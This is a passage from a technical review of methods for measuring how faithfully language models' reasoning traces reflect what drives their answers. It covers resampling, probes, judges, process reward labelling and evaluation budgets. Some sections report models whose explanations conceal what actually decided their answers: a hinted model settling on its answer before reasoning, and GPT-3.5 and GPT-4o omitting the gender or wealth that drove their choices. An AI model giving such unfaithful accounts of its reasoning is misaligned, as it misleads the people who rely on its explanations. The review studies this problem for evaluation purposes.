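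Removing the shared features had a much larger effect than removing the same number of random features that were active in only one of the runs. For Qwen3-8B on easy science questions, the average fall was 0.92 for the shared features and at most 0.18 for the random sets. The difference was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, where the average falls were 0.37 and at most 0.20.

Removing the strongest features from the first run had nearly the same effect as removing an equal number of shared features, so shared features may matter partly because they are strong. Strength is probably not the whole explanation, though, because removing unshared features with similar total strength had much less effect.

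The paper also includes three overlap scores, which compare the two lists without removing anything. They are the cosine similarity of the feature strengths, the share of all active features that appear on both lists, and how strongly the features from the first run reappear in the second. These scores barely predict Δp. Examples with above-median cosine similarity had a 54% chance of an above-median Δp, compared with 50% for all examples. The scores also save little compute, since the two runs are already complete and the removal needs at most one more pass.

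A high Δp may not mean that the trace mattered. If a model ignored its trace completely, its internal activity before the answer would be almost the same in both runs. The runs would then share nearly all their features, and removing those features would greatly reduce the answer's probability, so the trace would look highly faithful. A simple check would be to replace the trace with one from an unrelated question, which should make Δp fall.

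Like unlearning, the test works only when the model gives the same answer with and without the trace. It also needs a sparse autoencoder for the model and layer being tested. The paper used published autoencoders for five models of up to 9 billion parameters. Anyone testing a model without a published autoencoder would have to train one first.

In a small comparison using Llama-3.1-8B on logic questions, Δp had a correlation of about 0.10 with the corruption tests, 0.25 with unlearning, and 0.30 with a metric based on the model's internal circuits. Higher values of the circuit metric mean less faithful traces, so unless the paper reversed its sign, that metric and Δp tended to disagree about which traces were faithful.

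### What each method was checked against

Only the two methods from Bogdan and colleagues have a reported comparison with resampling:

| Method | Passes per trace | Compared with resampling? | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from selected heads | One | Yes, correlation of 0.22 | Effects on later sentences |
| Sentence masking | One per sentence | Yes, correlation of 0.20 | Effects between pairs of sentences |
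| AttriCoT | One per unit | No | Fall in probability after deleting top-ranked units |
| Span masking in training | One per span | No | Accuracy of the trained model |
| Information-flow metrics | A few | No | Whether traces mention a hint, for two models |
| Comparison with supporting steps | Several per step | No | Response to secret answers and outlines |
| Shared-feature removal (Δp) | A few per layer | No | Removal of other features |

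Ko and colleagues released rollouts that show how the chance of a correct answer changes from token to token. Someone could group those changes by step and compare them with AttriCoT's scores. This comparison with resampling would require only forward passes, with no new rollouts.

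## Can a judge model or an activation probe predict the costly score?

So far, predictors can replace only part of the costly measurement. After the importance of some steps is measured by resampling or deletion, a model is trained or prompted to predict the scores of the others. A judge is a language model that rates each step from a prompt alone, while a critic is a language model fine-tuned on measured scores. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a step. In the two main studies, critics and probes did better than judges, which did poorly, but critics and probes need thousands of measured steps as training data. Their results also look much better on test sets where half the steps matter than on whole traces, where perhaps one in fifty does.

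### Finding the steps that matter

Du and colleagues define the importance of a step as its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

V(s) is the probability that the model reaches the trace's original answer when it continues from s, the text before the step. Q(s, a) is the same probability after step a is added to s. These probabilities were estimated from 50 rollouts per step, and a step is called consequential if it raises or lowers the probability by more than 0.1.

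Three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters answered 180 maths problems ten times each, with extended "thinking" mode switched off. The smallest model also answered 90 of the problems with thinking mode on, which produced traces of hundreds of steps, sometimes more than 1,000. To save compute, Du and colleagues dropped thinking traces with more than 600 steps and kept the other 81%. A predictor that needs little compute would save the most on the traces they dropped.

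With 50 rollouts on each side of a step, a change of 0.1 is no larger than the typical sampling error. Changepoint detection reduces this error by pooling rollouts across steps, assuming that the probability stays level for long stretches and jumps at a few points. The algorithm divides the trace into level segments and applies a penalty for each boundary, so it adds one only where the rollouts clearly support it. If the probability is level for 25 steps on each side of a jump, each side has 1,250 rollouts. The standard error of the difference then falls from about 0.10 to 0.02, so a jump of 0.1 is about five times the standard error. In simulations, the algorithm found a jump of this size 54% of the time with 10 steps on each side and 96% of the time with 25.

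Du and colleagues then applied two filters. A jump had to exceed 0.1 with at least 95% probability, and it had to be traceable to a single step in the data. Of 17,310 boundaries, 10,061 passed the first filter and 7,563 passed both.

The resulting labels are reliable. When Du and colleagues ran the procedure on half of the rollouts, 97 to 99% of the steps it picked were confirmed on the other half, compared with 10 to 36% for a test that compares each pair of neighbouring points separately. *Forking Fast* (2026) also uses changepoints, but to estimate from fewer rollouts how the distribution of answers changes along a trace.

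Pooling works badly when the probability climbs gradually. In simulated traces with a climb spread over five steps, the procedure attributed the climb to a single step 81% of the time. Du and colleagues estimate that 4 to 13% of traces contain such climbs, with the highest rate in thinking mode. The second filter also discards about a quarter of the large jumps because their exact position is uncertain, so a predictor that flags the right step in one of those cases apparently gets no credit.

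### Judges and critics

Only 1.8% of the steps in the main test set were consequential, so a predictor that labeled every step unimportant would be 98.2% accurate. Du and colleagues therefore used PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve. To compute it, you rank all steps by predicted importance and work down the list. At each point, precision is the share of steps so far that are consequential, and recall is the share of all consequential steps found so far. PR-AUC is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.018 here.

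| Predictor | Traces | PR-AUC | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge | All | 0.065 | About 0.6 |
| Critics | Wrong final answer | 0.28–0.30 | About 0.6 |
| Critics | Right final answer | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 |

The best judge, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, scored about one-ninth of the noise ceiling. It had the question, the correct answer and the whole trace, and it rated how much each step changed the probability of the final answer. Du and colleagues also had judges estimate the probability before and after a step and took the difference, but the results were no better than chance at any model size. Direct ratings improved with size, starting from a score of 0.021 for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters. No judge had more than 32 billion parameters, so a frontier model might do better.

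Fine-tuning the critics helped far more than making them larger. After fine-tuning on 80% of the traces from five problem sets, the smallest critic did about as well as the largest.

Their advantage on traces with wrong answers may come partly from an easy pattern. In those traces, steps that state the final answer are consequential more often than any other type, because the model often reaches its wrong answer only at the end. A critic could therefore score well by flagging closing steps. In traces with right answers, the consequential steps are more often moments of doubt or checking, which are hard to tell apart. The geometry trace is typical, with two nearly identical doubts, only one of which changed the outcome.

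In traces with wrong answers, the critics' most confident picks are more useful than their overall scores suggest. Among the 0.5% of steps they ranked highest, 55 to 60% were consequential, close to the ceiling of 61 to 62%. In traces with right answers, only 8 to 16% were, against a ceiling of 72%. Even with wrong answers, looking only at the top 0.5% would miss most of the consequential steps. Out of 10,000 steps, it would select 50, about 29 of them consequential. If 2% of all the steps are consequential, that is 29 out of 200, or about one in seven.

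Consequential steps were harder to predict in thinking traces, where they made up only about 0.5% of steps. The critics reached a PR-AUC of 0.037 to 0.066, against a ceiling of about 0.3.

A trained critic needs little compute. The prompt puts the whole trace before the step to be rated, so software can reuse the stored computation for the trace and read only the step again. Rating every step then takes about twice as many tokens as the trace contains. The judges saved less compute because they wrote out their own reasoning before each rating. But training a critic first requires measuring the score with rollouts. The critics for thinking traces were trained on 42,000 steps with 50 rollouts each, or 2.1 million rollouts in total.

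### Probes for removable steps

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, report much higher accuracy, but for a different kind of importance. They count a step as important if the model can't reach the correct answer without it. They tested five reasoning models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters on two sets of maths problems. They kept only traces that ended in the right answer, and only for problems that the model got wrong at least four times out of five without a trace. They also removed steps that gave the answer away, and cut each trace at the earliest point where it was enough to produce the answer.

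Deleting a single step from a full trace rarely changed anything, because traces are repetitive. Nikankin and colleagues therefore looked for a small set of steps that was sufficient by itself. A trace of 50 steps has about a quadrillion subsets, too many to test, so they used a greedy procedure that deletes one step at a time and never restores any.

1. It starts from the last step and works backwards, using gradients to estimate how strongly each earlier step influenced the later ones. It drops the steps with little direct or indirect influence, and these get the label "removable".
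2. It then tries to delete the remaining steps one by one, starting with the least influential. A deletion stands if the model still answers correctly in at least four of five attempts and the shortened trace is not too unlike what the model would write. The steps that survive get the label "important".

Steps deleted in the second stage get no label, because Nikankin and colleagues consider them intermediate cases. These make up 40 to 53% of steps on average, depending on the model and dataset.

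The labels also depend on the order of deletion. If steps 4 and 9 both state that x = 7, the procedure deletes whichever one it tries first and then has to keep the other. A step labeled "important" is therefore necessary in the final set of steps but may be redundant in the full trace.

The probe averages the model's activations over the tokens of a step, at every layer, and passes the result to a small neural network. On test sets with equal numbers of removable and important steps, the probe was right 80 to 84% of the time. Gemini-2.5-Pro, as a judge, was right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Having Gemini rate 1,500 steps for each combination of model and dataset cost about $150 in total, or roughly a cent per step.

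The probe result could be circular. The probe reads activations from the same model whose gradients determined which steps the procedure dropped first, so it might have learned to reproduce the gradient ranking. To check, Nikankin and colleagues made new labels by trying deletions in random order. Probes trained on those labels were right 75 to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for probes trained on random labels, so the gradient ranking can't explain most of the result.

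The probe result has two smaller weaknesses. Nikankin and colleagues seem to have split the training and test sets by step rather than by problem, so the probe may have seen other steps from the same trace during training. They also report the best test accuracy from 30 rounds of training, which slightly overstates the probe's accuracy.

### Does the text contain the information?

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the text alone is probably not enough to identify important steps. Their comparison of the probe with the judge is weak evidence for this, because the probe was trained on labelled examples and the judge was given none. The judge was also prompted to assess whether later sentences would lose their logical basis if a step were removed, while the labels depended on whether the model could still produce the answer. A calculation can be logically necessary and still be removable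 if the model can do it internally. Classifiers trained on the labels but given only the text did better than the judge, though not as well as the probe.

In another experiment, however, they had one model read traces written by another and trained a probe on the reader's activations. It predicted the writer's labels about as well as a probe on the writer's own activations. The reader had only the problem and the trace, so the text must contain most of what the probe needs. A better conclusion is that a model can extract the information from the text, but an untrained judge doesn't report it reliably. This also fits the large gap between judges and critics in Du and colleagues' results.

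Context matters in either case. When the model processed each step without the problem or the earlier steps, the probe's accuracy on the larger dataset fell by 10 to 25 percentage points.

### How 80% accuracy becomes 7% precision

The probe's test sets were half important steps, which makes its accuracy hard to compare with results on whole traces. Suppose a detector has 80% sensitivity, so that it flags 80% of the steps that matter, and 80% specificity, so that it correctly passes over 80% of the steps that don't. If p is the share of steps that matter, its precision is

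0.8p / [0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)].

If 180 of 10,000 steps (1.8%) matter, the detector flags 144 of those 180. It also flags 20% of the other 9,820, which is 1,964 false alarms. Only 144 of the 2,108 flagged steps matter, so the precision is about 7%.

| Share of steps that matter | Example | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Balanced test set | 80% |
| 37% | Labelled steps from one model in Nikankin and colleagues' study | 70% |
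| 1.8% | Du and colleagues' main test set | 7% |
| 0.5% | Du and colleagues' thinking traces | 2% |

If 1.8% of steps matter, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 1.5% for half of the flags to be right.

The same reasoning allows a rough comparison of the two studies. If a detector's scores for important and unimportant steps follow bell curves of equal width, 80% accuracy on balanced data corresponds to a PR-AUC of about 0.23 when 1.8% of steps matter. That is slightly below what the critics achieved on traces with wrong answers. On traces with right answers, the only kind that Nikankin and colleagues used, the critics' PR-AUC corresponds to a balanced accuracy of roughly 70%. The probe is still more accurate there by about 10 percentage points, a much smaller advantage than it appears from the original figures.

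Leaving out the intermediate steps probably explains part of the remaining gap, because those are the hardest to classify. The definitions may explain more. Du and colleagues prove a relationship that shows how far apart two notions of importance can be. If the model writes step a with probability π, then comparing a with the other steps it could have written, instead of with its average behaviour, gives

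A_other = A / (1 − π).

Suppose the model writes the same calculation 95% of the time, and the chance of the final answer is 0.02 higher with that calculation than its overall average. The chance is then 0.02/0.05 = 0.40 higher than in the 5% of cases where the model writes something else. The step is inconsequential by Du and colleagues' definition even though the answer may depend heavily on it.

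Routine calculations are also likely to matter more under deletion, as in the train-journey example. This helps explain why 17 to 30% of the steps in the shortened traces counted as important in one study and under 2% in the other. It also means a probe trained on removability can't replace resampling, however accurate it is. Testing the same kind of probe on advantage labels would show whether activations also help predict those, and Du and colleagues have released their rollouts.

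### Fewer rollouts per training label

Researchers who train process reward models face a similar labelling cost. These models score each step of a solution for correctness, usually in maths, and training them takes hundreds of thousands of labelled steps. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces human labels with rollouts, in which a separate "completer" model finishes the solution eight times from each step. The hard label is 1 if any of the eight attempts reaches the correct answer, and the soft label is the share that do.

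Eight rollouts is far fewer than Du and colleagues' 50, but training can tolerate noisy labels because the errors partly average out over many examples. *Math-Shepherd* compared its automatic labels with hand labels for 160 steps. Hard labels from the strongest completer were right 86% of the time with only four rollouts. More rollouts made the hard labels less accurate, because a single success is enough to mark a step as correct. If the completer has a 10% chance of recovering from a wrong step, at least one attempt succeeds 34% of the time with four rollouts, 57% of the time with eight, and almost always with 50. The soft labels, however, got closer to the human ones as the number of rollouts grew.

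Du and colleagues point out that if the completer isn't the model that wrote the solution, its chance of success from a given step may differ from that model's. Its rollouts may then give a wrong estimate of how much the step mattered to the original model.

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces OmegaPRM, which reduces the number of steps to test by using binary search to find the first error in a solution with a wrong answer. It generates eight rollouts from the midpoint. If any reaches the correct answer, the method treats the first half as sound and searches the second half. Otherwise, it searches the first half.

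In an eight-step solution with an error in step 7, the search would test after steps 4, 6 and 7. Some rollouts succeed after steps 4 and 6, but none succeed after step 7, so step 7 is the first error. A solution in 16 pieces needs about four tests, or 32 rollouts, while testing every piece takes 128. The saving grows with length, and 400 steps would need about nine tests.

Luo and colleagues collected 15 million labels with the same compute that yields 200,000 when every step is tested. Binary search over 16 pieces saves only a factor of about four, so most of this 75-fold gain must come from something else. The method also stores its rollouts and searches the failed ones for errors, instead of generating new solutions to search.

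The OmegaPRM labels were good enough to train a reward model. Luo and colleagues had a Gemini model answer each of 500 maths problems 64 times and used reward models to weight the votes. Accuracy was 69.4% with a reward model trained on OmegaPRM labels, 67.2% with one trained on labels from testing every step, and 67.6% with one trained on human labels. The OmegaPRM training set was larger than the one from testing every step, so the comparison doesn't show that its individual labels were better.

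### Errors and influences

Finding an error is a different task from measuring faithfulness. A competent reader can detect a flaw in the argument without knowing what the model would have written next. A step can contain an error that the model later ignores, or be correct and have no influence on the answer.

An experiment by Du and colleagues illustrates the second case. They gave a small model 100 accounts of personal conflicts and asked whether the author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the traces had at least one consequential step. When the prompt added that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong, only 15% did. In one example, the model was almost certain to give the hinted answer before it wrote its first step. Searching such a trace for mistakes would miss the main problem, that the reasoning did not affect the answer.

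The difference also affects which predictors work. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares reward models trained on three kinds of label. On a benchmark for finding errors, human labels gave the best results with the fewest examples, judge labels came second, and rollout labels came last despite having the most examples. Judges are therefore better suited to finding errors than to estimating importance. A judge can check correctness by reading the argument, but advantage depends on what a particular model was likely to do.

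### When binary search fails

Binary search needs a property that changes once and stays changed. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) explains that logical error meets this condition by definition, because a solution that contains an error still contains it after you add more steps. But rollouts only show whether the model can still reach the correct answer, and models often recover from errors.

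In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), inserting a wrong first step typically lowered accuracy by only 3.7 to 11.4%, and one large model was unaffected. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that every model it covers, from 7 to 671 billion parameters, had some ability to recover.

Suppose step 3 of a 16-step solution is wrong and the model recovers from it 10% of the time. The search begins with eight rollouts from step 8. If at least one succeeds, which has a 57% chance of happening, the search moves to steps 9 to 16 and never finds the error. If the model recovers half the time, the search misses the error in more than 99% of cases. The method therefore becomes less reliable as models get better at recovering from errors. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) addresses this by having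 a judge check whether a step was correct when a later correction might have rescued the answer.

The opposite mistake occurs on hard problems, where all eight rollouts can fail even though every step so far is sound. Luo and colleagues state that they assume neither mistake happens during the search. To reduce both, they filtered out questions that were too easy or too hard.

Advantage is even less suitable for binary search, because the probability of the final answer can rise and fall several times. Suppose the probability starts at 0.3, jumps to 0.9 at step 5, drops to 0.3 at step 9 and reaches 1 at step 14. A search for the point where it passes 0.5 would test after step 8, find 0.9 and continue in the first half. It would identify step 5 but miss the changes at steps 9 and 14.

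Some traces have no decisive step. When the small Qwen model in Du and colleagues' study reached a wrong answer in thinking mode, its probability of giving that answer rose gradually in 59% of cases. A single step accounted for at least half of the rise in only 24% of cases.

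## How should a limited evaluation budget be spent?

The best use of a limited budget depends on what the results are for. To compare two models on average, it is usually best to test many examples with only a few rollouts each. A proxy metric can reduce the number of rollouts needed, but only if it correlates well with the reference metric. Judging a single trace takes many rollouts on that trace. To find the few steps that matter in a large collection, a researcher can screen every step with a proxy and resample the ones it flags, though this saves less than it seems to.

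### Which errors matter

In a comparison of two models' average scores, random errors in individual scores mostly average out, and a constant error cancels if it is the same for both models. An error that differs between the models can bias the comparison. Tests that remove the trace can introduce such an error when one model is more accurate than the other.

Random error matters most to someone auditing a single trace. A constant error matters less, as long as the auditor set the threshold for concern using the same metric.

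False alarms are acceptable when screening for important steps, but misses are not. Resampling will show that a wrongly flagged step had no effect, but a step that was not flagged won't be checked again.

### More examples or more rollouts?

Suppose a researcher wants an average over m examples and generates R rollouts for each. The true value differs between examples with a standard deviation of σ_b, and single rollouts vary around each example's value with a standard deviation of σ_w. The variance of the average is then

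σ_b²/m + σ_w²/(mR).

More rollouts reduce only the second term, while more examples reduce both. But a new example usually costs more than a new rollout. If each example has a fixed cost c₀ and each rollout costs c₁, a budget B pays for m = B/(c₀ + c₁R) examples, and the variance becomes

(σ_b² + σ_w²/R)(c₀ + c₁R)/B.

When this is multiplied out, only two terms in the numerator depend on R: σ_b²c₁R, which grows with R, and σ_w²c₀/R, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

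R = (σ_w/σ_b) × √(c₀/c₁).

For example, a researcher might ask how often a model reaches its original answer again after rewriting the last quarter of its trace. If a trace has 4,000 tokens, each example costs 4,000 tokens and each rollout 1,000. With σ_b = 0.2 and σ_w = 0.4, the best R is 2 × √4 = 4. A budget of 4 million tokens then gives these results:

| Rollouts per example | Examples | Standard error (percentage points) |
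|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 667 | 1.34 |
| 4 | 500 | 1.26 |
| 8 | 333 | 1.34 |
| 50 | 74 | 2.42 |

Setting R to twice or half its best value raises the error by only 6%, so rough guesses for the two standard deviations are good enough. Reaching the same precision with 50 rollouts, the number Du and colleagues used to measure individual steps, would take about 3.6 times the budget needed with four.

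*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) covers the extreme case in which only responses count toward the budget, so one response per prompt is best. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), which deals with training, points out that new prompts usually take compute too, because the model has to read each one. Its best R, derived from an error bound instead of a variance, grows with the 2/3 power of the ratio of compute per prompt to compute per rollout. If that ratio rises eightfold, the best R rises fourfold under this rule and 2.8-fold under the square-root rule.

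The formula works only for scores that are simple averages over rollouts, which KL divergence is not. Adding more examples does not change the upward bias of KL divergence.

When the set of questions is fixed, as in a standard benchmark, rollouts should go where the answers vary most. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, recommends running a small pilot on every question, then dividing the remaining budget in proportion to each question's estimated standard deviation. A question with a standard deviation of 0.5 would get 2.5 times as many samples as one with 0.2. But a small pilot can miss variation. If a model gives the same answer to a question 90% of the time, five pilot samples will all agree 59% of the time. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the question gets no further samples.

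### Correcting a proxy with a few costly scores

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine many proxy scores with a few reference scores without inheriting the proxy's bias. The researcher scores a large set of N examples with the proxy and a random sample of n others with both metrics. The estimate is

(average proxy score on the N examples) − (average of proxy minus reference on the n examples).

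At the speeds Sun and colleagues measured, running the unlearning test on 10,000 suitable traces would take 139 days on one graphics card. The filler-token test would take seven minutes on the same traces, and running the unlearning test on 200 more would take under three days. Scores from both tests on those 200 traces can be used to correct the filler-token average from the large set. For example, if the 200 traces average 0.13 with filler tokens and 0.20 with unlearning, the difference is 0.07. If the large set averages 0.12 with filler tokens, the corrected estimate is 0.12 + 0.07 = 0.19.

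This estimate is unbiased however bad the proxy is, but a bad proxy can make it less precise than the 200 unlearning scores alone. If the two metrics have the same spread and N is very large, this happens whenever their correlation is below 0.5. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this by multiplying the proxy scores by a weight λ, which the researcher estimates from the data. For large N, the variance is that of (reference − λ × proxy), divided by n. The best λ leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the reference's variance, where ρ is the correlation between the two metrics. The n costly scores are therefore worth as much as

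n/(1 − ρ²)

costly scores without a proxy. A useless proxy gets a weight near zero and does almost no harm.

| Correlation with the reference | Costly scores saved | What 100 costly scores are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 104 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 133 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 196 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 526 |

The savings are small unless the correlation is high, and the correlations found so far for faithfulness metrics are low. Masking had an average correlation of 0.20 with resampling, which would save 4%, and Δp had a correlation of about 0.25 with unlearning, which would save 6%. These savings are rough estimates, since they depend on the correlation across the examples being averaged, while the masking result compares pairs of sentences within a trace.

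Rollout noise also limits the savings, because a proxy can't predict it. In the four-rollout case, noise accounts for half the variance of each example's score (0.4²/4 = 0.04, the same as σ_b²). Even a proxy that gave every example's true value would have a correlation of only 0.71 with the measured scores, so adding it could at most match the precision of twice as many measured scores.

The correction applies only to the average. It raises every unlearning estimate in the example by the same 0.07, so it can't show which individual traces the proxy got wrong.

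### Measured savings

The savings measured so far come from evaluations of answer and translation quality, not of faithfulness. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) used two automated raters, which makes their study the closest to the situation here. They estimated how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 on questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The reference was the majority verdict of ten judgments by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the proxy was a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned to predict those verdicts. Combining the two reached a typical error of 0.05 with about 40% of the budget that the reference alone needed, not counting the fine-tuning.

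They also derived how often to use the reference when the proxy isn't free. If the proxy costs c_g per example and the reference c_h, the best rate is

√[(c_g/c_h) × MSE/(V − MSE)],

where V is the variance of the reference scores and MSE is the proxy's mean squared error. If the proxy costs 1% as much as the reference and its MSE is a quarter of V, the researcher should use the reference on 5.8% of examples. The total cost for a given precision is then about 34% of what the reference alone would cost. If the MSE is nearly as large as V, the researcher should drop the proxy.

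A more refined version uses the reference more often where the proxy is likely to be wrong. This added little on the ordinary datasets, partly because the proxy estimated its own uncertainty poorly. The savings were also smaller when the researchers estimated V and the MSE by scoring the first 200 examples with the reference, instead of taking those values from similar data.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, compared translation systems, with human ratings as the reference. They proved that the relevant correlation for comparing two systems is between the difference in a metric's scores for their translations and the difference in the human ratings. This correlation averaged 0.17 to 0.25 on their six datasets, compared with 0.27 to 0.43 for single translations. Squaring these figures suggests that a metric would save roughly 3 to 6% of human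 annotation when comparing two systems and 7 to 18% when rating one. The best metrics would save more than these averages suggest, but a metric that looks useful for scoring one model may help much less in comparing two.

Testing both systems on the same inputs is better because differences in difficulty then cancel. Using different inputs raised the variance by 16 to 181% with human ratings alone and by 11 to 167% with the combined method. Gao and colleagues also showed that relying on a proxy alone is risky. The 95% confidence intervals from GEMBA, which prompts a language model to rate translations, contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. After correction with human ratings, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time, as intended.

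*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, used as a judge, agreed with people's preferences in 68% of about 55,000 chatbot comparisons. If there were no ties and both sides won equally often, the correlation between the judge's labels and people's would be about 0.37, and adding the judge's labels to 100 human labels would give about the same precision as 116 human labels. To improve on this, the paper proposes training a classifier to predict where the judge and people will agree, and using the judge's labels only there.

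Most of this work assumes a sampling plan fixed in advance, so researchers who use earlier results to choose what to measure next need a different method. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops one for ranking LLMs.

### Sharing information between questions

Data from other questions can also make the estimate for each question more precise, without any proxy. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) compared what influenced a model's answers with what its explanations mentioned. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job and picked the woman in 74% of 100 responses. It still picked the woman 70% of the time after the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, and its explanations never mentioned gender.

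One method uses a helper model to list the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' genders or ages, and to rewrite the question with one concept removed or changed. A concept's effect is the KL divergence between the answer distributions for the two versions. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across a question's concepts, between these effects and how often the explanations cite each concept.

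Most questions have only a few concepts, and 50 responses per version give noisy estimates of the effects. Matton and colleagues therefore fitted two hierarchical models. One assumes that concepts in the same category, such as social identity, have effects of similar size, though not necessarily in the same direction. If most identity concepts have small effects, this model shrinks a large but noisy estimate for another identity concept. The other model assumes that each question's faithfulness score varies around an average for the whole dataset.

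They tested three models on 30 questions about social bias (BBQ) and 30 from medical exams (MedQA). This took 14,900 responses per model for BBQ and 17,200 for MedQA. The table gives the average scores with 90% credible intervals:

| Model | BBQ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

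The intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain, and more responses per question would hardly help. The second model fixes the standard deviation between questions at 1, so with 30 questions the interval would extend about 0.30 on either side of the average even if every effect were known exactly. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many questions.

Matton and colleagues report that the averages changed by no more than 0.03 once they used 15 or more questions. But they averaged over 1,000 random samples from the same 30 questions, and such an average stays stable even if individual samples vary widely.

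Pooling is less suitable for judging a single explanation, because it makes unusual questions look more typical, and auditors are often looking for the unusual ones. One BBQ question asks which of two volunteers, a rich man and a low-income man, is "generally incompetent". GPT-4o's answers depended mostly on the men's wealth, which its explanations never mentioned. The plain correlation for the question's three concepts is −0.50, but pooling raised the score to −0.34, closer to the dataset's average of 0.56. The pooled score's 90% interval was still wide, from −0.92 to 0.28.

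### Auditing one trace

Pooling rollouts from neighbouring steps in a trace can also improve precision without requiring more rollouts. Du and colleagues simulated traces with a single jump of 0.2 in the probability of the answer, using 50 rollouts per point. Their changepoint method, which pools rollouts across stretches where the probability is level, identified the right step 73 to 77% of the time, compared with 38 to 42% for comparing each pair of neighbouring points separately. The pairwise method also reported a jump in 14 to 25% of traces that had none, compared with fewer than 0.04% for the changepoint method.

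An auditor can also start by measuring widely spaced steps, then fill in only the gaps across which the probability changed. At 50 rollouts per step, measuring every step of a 400-step trace takes 20,000 rollouts. Measuring every tenth step takes about 2,000, and filling in three gaps brings the total to about 3,400. The auditor may miss a change that reverses within ten steps.

### Screening for important steps

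When there are many traces, a judge, critic or probe can choose which steps to resample. The detector in the earlier example, with 80% sensitivity and specificity, flags 2,108 of 10,000 steps, including 144 of the 180 that matter. Resampling only the flagged steps takes more than a fifth of the work of a full sweep, because neighbouring steps share rollouts in a full sweep and isolated steps can't. If the flags are scattered at random, the researcher still needs rollouts from about 3,800 of the 10,000 points.

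Isolated steps also can't be pooled, so detecting a change of 0.1 would take 392 rollouts per point, or about 1.5 million for all the flagged steps. A full sweep with 50 rollouts per point takes 500,000 and can often detect changes of that size by pooling. With this detector, screening for small effects would therefore take three times as much computation as measuring everything.

A stricter screen saves compute. If Du and colleagues' critics flag only the top 0.5% of steps, measuring five points on each side of every flagged step, with 50 rollouts per point, takes 5% as many rollouts as a full sweep. In Du and colleagues' simulations, these measurements were enough to detect a jump of 0.2 in 88% of cases. But such a screen catches only about one in seven of the steps that matter, even on traces with wrong answers.

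Resampling the flagged steps shows how many flags were right. To estimate how many important steps the screen missed, the researcher also has to resample a random selection of unflagged steps. In the first example, 36 of the 7,892 unflagged steps matter, so a random 500 would contain about two. Finding two suggests about 32 misses in total, with a 95% interval from 4 to 113, so the screen could have found from 56 to 97% of the important steps. With a sample of 2,000, that range would narrow to about 68 to 90%. Even finding none in 500 would be compatible with up to 47 misses.

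The test applied to this sample has to be strict, because a 5% false-positive rate would add about 25 false alarms to the two real finds.

The 500 steps can be sampled with unequal probabilities. In their work on cost-optimal evaluation, Angelopoulos and colleagues let the chance of a costly measurement vary between items, as long as it is never zero, and weight each result by the inverse of that chance. A researcher could sample more heavily from steps that were almost flagged. If every unflagged step instead has the same 500 in 7,892 chance of being sampled, each important step in the sample counts as about 16 important steps.

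### Spreading the cost of training

A critic or probe also has a fixed cost, because someone has to measure the steps it learns from. If this fixed cost is F, measuring a trace in full costs C, and screening a trace and following up on any flags costs c, then screening breaks even after F/(C − c) traces.

The training labels for the thinking-trace critics took 2.1 million rollouts. Measuring a 300-step trace in full takes 15,000, so the labels used as many rollouts as measuring 140 such traces. If screening with the critics reduces the rollouts per trace by 80%, it saves rollouts overall only in studies of more than 175 traces. A study of 1,000 traces would then take 5.1 million rollouts instead of 15 million, but a study of 100 would take 2.4 million instead of 1.5 million.

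The break-even point also depends on which method the predictor replaces. Labelling 5,000 texts to train Yang and colleagues' Shapley predictor would take about 255 hours. The predictor would save that much time after about 5,000 further texts if it replaced the accurate estimates it learns from, but only after more than 260,000 if it replaced KernelSHAP at 200 samples, which takes 3.5 seconds per text but is very noisy.

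If the training labels come from the traces under study, those traces no longer need measuring. But using the same labels to correct the predictor's bias would make the predictor look too accurate. The simple solution is to train on half the labels and correct with the other half. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) instead divides the labels into several parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the rest, so every label is used for both training and correction. In its experiments, this gave narrower and more stable confidence intervals than splitting the labels in half.

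A critic learns how one model tends to continue its traces, so a new version of that model may need new labels. A developer who retrained the critic for each of five versions would have to screen 175 traces per version to break even.
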